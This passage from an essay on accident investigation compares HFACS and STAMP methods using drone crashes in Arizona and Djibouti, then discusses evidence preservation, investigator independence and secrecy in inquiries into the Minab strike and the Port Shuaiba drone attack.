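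The categories can also hide load. In one accident, other crews working on a special payload interrupted the pre-launch checklist. Manning and colleagues classified this as an organisational influence because no procedure covered such interruptions. That is reasonable, but an investigator who looked for interruptions among the preconditions would find none.

### The Predator B crash in Arizona

In April 2006, a Predator B drone on a night border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection ran the mission, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot. *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and colleagues, applied HFACS to the facts gathered by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US civil accident investigator.

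The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the pilot's console, moving a lever forward let fuel reach the engine, and moving it to the middle stopped the engine. On the camera console, the same lever's middle position locked the camera's iris. When the pilot's lower screen went blank, the pilot switched control of the aircraft to the camera console without following the checklist, which required the crew to match the levers first. The camera console's lever was in the middle, so switching control shut down the engine.

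The pilot noticed the aircraft losing altitude and turned off the ground data link, expecting the aircraft to climb and circle by itself. But without engine power, the aircraft had cut its satellite connection to save the battery, and the automatic restart needed that connection. An instructor who should have been in the ground station came back after the pilot telephoned, and saw almost at once that the controls were in the wrong position.

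Carrigan and colleagues list four unsafe acts, four preconditions, two failures of supervision and six organisational influences. The pilot had missed five of the 32 required training events and had no simulator for practising emergencies. A trainee official had approved the pilot verbally, on condition that an instructor was present. The consoles had locked up 16 times in the previous five months.

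The facts also suggest a load problem. The checklist assumed that a technician would act as co-pilot during the switch and that the camera operator would stay seated. Neither happened, so the pilot dealt with the fault, the switch and the aircraft without their help. Carrigan and colleagues report no measurement of workload, so the load problem is an inference. They recommend that the system block a switch when the levers don't match, which would protect the aircraft however busy the pilot was.

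The NTSB named two causes, the pilot's failure to follow the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the lockups, incomplete maintenance procedures and weak oversight as contributing factors. Carrigan and colleagues argue that HFACS uncovered organisational causes that the NTSB missed, such as the lack of a proper reliability analysis. They have a point, but nearly all their facts came from the NTSB's report. HFACS can prompt investigators to look for organisational causes, but it can't supply evidence that nobody collected. It also doesn't prevent hindsight bias. Carrigan and colleagues write that a breakdown was "only a matter of time", although the earlier lockups hadn't led to the loss of the aircraft.

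### When raters disagree

In *An Analysis of Human Causal Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Accidents*, Oncu and Yildiz (2014) classified the findings from three US Air Force drone accidents before looking at the official classifications. In one, a Predator returning to Djibouti on a cloudy night in 2011 hit the ground short of the runway. An altitude error had put it about 420 feet too low. The pilot had last mentioned the altitude more than five minutes earlier. At just over 600 feet, the sensor operator had recalibrated the infrared camera, a step that could blank the picture for up to 40 seconds.

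The official investigators had classified eight findings. Oncu and Yildiz chose the same category for four, the same category plus another for three, and different categories for one. They also saw a possible human error in a ninth finding, which the investigators had left unclassified.

The clearest disagreement concerned the pilot's failure to keep checking the altitude. The investigators called it a breakdown in visual scan, while Oncu and Yildiz called it a procedural error and a failure by the crew to monitor each other. An air force might respond to the first diagnosis by training pilots to scan their instruments, and to the second by changing how crews work together. Overload could have caused either problem, but none of these categories records it.

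Two people classifying three accidents together cannot show how often raters disagree in general. They also used findings that the investigators had already written, so the comparison leaves out disagreement about what should count as a finding. Manning and colleagues warn that their own classification was partly subjective.

Some categories also include a judgment of the crew's choices. Both sets of raters classified the camera recalibration as "task misprioritization", yet the crew thought a fogged or faulty sensor was hiding the runway, so fixing the picture may have seemed urgent. Investigators should have at least two people classify the findings separately, publish the disagreements, and show the timeline beside the categories so that readers can judge for themselves.

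### Mapping control and feedback

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a different approach, called STAMP. Investigators draw the organisation as a set of controllers, from the crew up to the manufacturer and the government. Each controller gives instructions, receives feedback and acts on beliefs about what is happening below. The investigators then ask why each instruction seemed right to the person who gave it.

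In the Arizona case, Carrigan and colleagues classify the unresolved lockups as complacency. But they report that the lockups had a lower priority because the aircraft was supposed to fly a pre-set route if it lost contact. An investigator drawing a control map would put that belief at the centre and look for information that could have corrected it. In another case, the map might show that a general keeps calling a commander because no display at headquarters shows the general what is happening.

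A control map takes longer to make and does not produce totals that researchers can compare across 56 accidents, so HFACS is better for finding patterns in many accidents. The map is better for explaining how load built up in a single accident.

### What to preserve and what to ask

Whichever method investigators choose, they need evidence that can disappear within hours or days.

| Evidence to preserve | Question to answer |
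|---|---|
| Screen recordings, system logs and radio traffic | What was the commander doing, and what could the commander see? |
| The software's version, inputs, warnings and output | What did the automation recommend, and could a person have spotted the error? |
| Times of proposals, approvals and deadlines | How long was available for each check, and how long did it take? |
| Rosters, people actually present, duty hours and sleep | Did the staffing match the job task analysis? |
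| Calls, chats and orders from superiors | What did superiors ask for, and what did the commander put off to answer them? |

Investigators can easily lose the version of the software that was in use during the failure, because its makers fix it afterward. Palantir added checks to Maven after the Minab strike, so running today's version would not reproduce what staff saw in February. Investigators should also interview witnesses before showing them the recordings, because a recording can change what they remember.

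Staffing figures are of little use without knowing what tasks the staff had to do. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers and wounded dozens at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Survivors said medical resources were inadequate, but a US official replied that the post had six medics for 165 soldiers, twice as many medics as a rifle company of 140 would typically have, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. Investigators doing a task analysis would instead estimate how many badly wounded people six medics can treat at once.

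Finally, investigators can test whether other qualified crews would have made the same error by giving several of them the same displays, tasks and interruptions in a simulator. Mixing in uneventful missions keeps the crews from expecting a disaster. If most crews make the error, replacing the commander will not solve the problem. Even if ten crews all avoid it, as many as 26% of qualified crews might still make it (the 95% upper confidence bound), so the result doesn't prove that the original crew was unusually careless.

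The replacements need similar experience. The Arizona pilot had mostly flown the Predator A, on which crews do not have to match the levers. If pilots with the same background made the mistake and fully trained Predator B pilots did not, the main problem would be the decision to let the Arizona pilot fly.

### Who should investigate?

If the commander's load came partly from headquarters, the investigator should not report to headquarters. The Los Angeles Times reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, whose command carried out the Minab strike, also ordered the investigation. The officials working on it noticed the pressure from above, but an officer whose career depends on the people who set the pace of operations has a strong reason to emphasize the analysts' mistakes over that pressure.

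The Pentagon may also be keeping people with relevant expertise out of its investigations. Remaining staff at its civilian protection centre said they are not allowed to investigate incidents such as Minab, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

The Army conducted its own investigation of the attack at Port Shuaiba and concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties. Some soldiers' sworn statements in the same report conflict with this conclusion, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who was wounded in the attack, has asked for an outside investigation. Outsiders need security clearances and time to learn the system, but the NTSB's work in Arizona shows that a separate agency can examine both an operator and a manufacturer.

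An inspector general can examine decisions made above the level of a single mission. The DoD Office of Inspector General published its review of the Pentagon's civilian-harm work on 13 May 2026. It found that meetings had stopped and that the department had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law requiring the civilian protection centre, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The inspectors warned that the department "may not comply" with a policy that federal law requires. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that reorganisation had caused some of the disruption and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm.

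The inspector general's independence is in doubt. Just Security notes that the Pentagon's previous inspector general was suddenly dismissed and that the successor's earlier ties to the Trump administration have caused concern. The Intercept (2026) reports that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Yet the review documented a possible breach of federal policy, which the department had little reason to welcome. Its timing was a greater weakness, because the office began the work at the end of 2024 and published it more than ten weeks after the Minab strike. It also assessed a programme, so it cannot replace an investigation of the strike.

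Warnings written before a failure are especially valuable because hindsight cannot have influenced them. In early 2025, Central Command asked to keep its full civilian-harm staff of 16 and warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* found that none of the 11 commands polled supported ending the programme. The memo shows that senior officials had been warned of the risk, but it does not prove that the cuts caused the strike.

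### Safety inquiries and disciplinary inquiries

A safety inquiry is meant to prevent future accidents, while a disciplinary inquiry is meant to establish whether someone broke a rule or neglected a duty. The difference affects what investigators can learn about load, because their most useful witness may be an officer who admits, "I approved it without looking." Few officers will say this if it could end their careers.

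The US Air Force therefore usually conducts a confidential safety investigation after a serious accident, alongside a separate accident investigation that produces a public report. Both can use the logs, but disciplinary authorities cannot use what witnesses told the safety investigators in confidence. However, this confidentiality means the public may never learn the most candid explanation.

Mixing fact-finding with judgements of conduct can mislead readers. A US official told the Associated Press that the Port Shuaiba inquiry had looked for facts and circumstances, and that an inquiry into wrongdoing would have needed a different approach. The lack of disciplinary recommendations is therefore weak evidence that nobody did anything wrong. But readers could easily take the claim that the Army made every effort as a judgement of conduct.

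### What secrecy costs

Secrecy can keep other crews from learning about a problem they share. Redactions in the Navy's Gettysburg report still prevent outsiders from judging how much the captain's workload contributed. The Army finished its Port Shuaiba investigation in June 2026 but did not begin briefing families until mid-November, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. The Army's report is nearly 400 pages long, with more than 50 pages completely blank, and contains little about how to prevent another such attack.

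The Minab report was still unpublished in early December, though officials had described it months earlier as nearly complete. The Straits Times reports that a House bill would require the Pentagon to give it to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion. But the Pentagon says the investigation is not finished, so under that wording the 30 days would not have started. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid. Congress had not settled the final defence bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

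Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who learned that a ship's crew fails when three particular events coincide could try to cause them. The armed forces could share those details with other crews, testers and cleared members of Congress, and publish the staffing, the time available for checks and the number of calls from superiors. The published facts would usually reveal much less about a weapon than its radar range does.

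### Does a focus on load excuse commanders?

Some officers will object that any commander who makes a fatal mistake can claim to have been busy. If investigators always accept this as an excuse, commanders have less reason to prepare, set priorities or admit that they need help.

Reconstructing the commander's load makes a false claim of overload easier to expose. Being busy is a poor excuse if the logs show that the commander had two free minutes and an obvious warning on the screen. If the commander had ten seconds for a check that takes 45, punishment will not give the next commander more time. Even then, investigators should ask what the commander could control, such as whether to postpone a call, send a drone home or tell a superior that the load was too high.

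A failure can have both personal and organisational causes, and neither kind excuses the other. About half of the Army's 18 human-error accidents had causes in at least two of the main categories. In Arizona, the partly trained pilot skipped a checklist, and the people who approved the flight did not make sure that the instructor stayed in the room.

Examining load can also identify other people who share responsibility. Investigators should say which office removed an assistant, who set the deadline and who rejected a warning, because if they blame only "the organisation", nobody in particular has to answer for the failure or fix its causes. A commander who reports being unable to supervise four drones but is ordered by a superior to continue bears less responsibility for a missed error than one who knew the same thing and said nothing.
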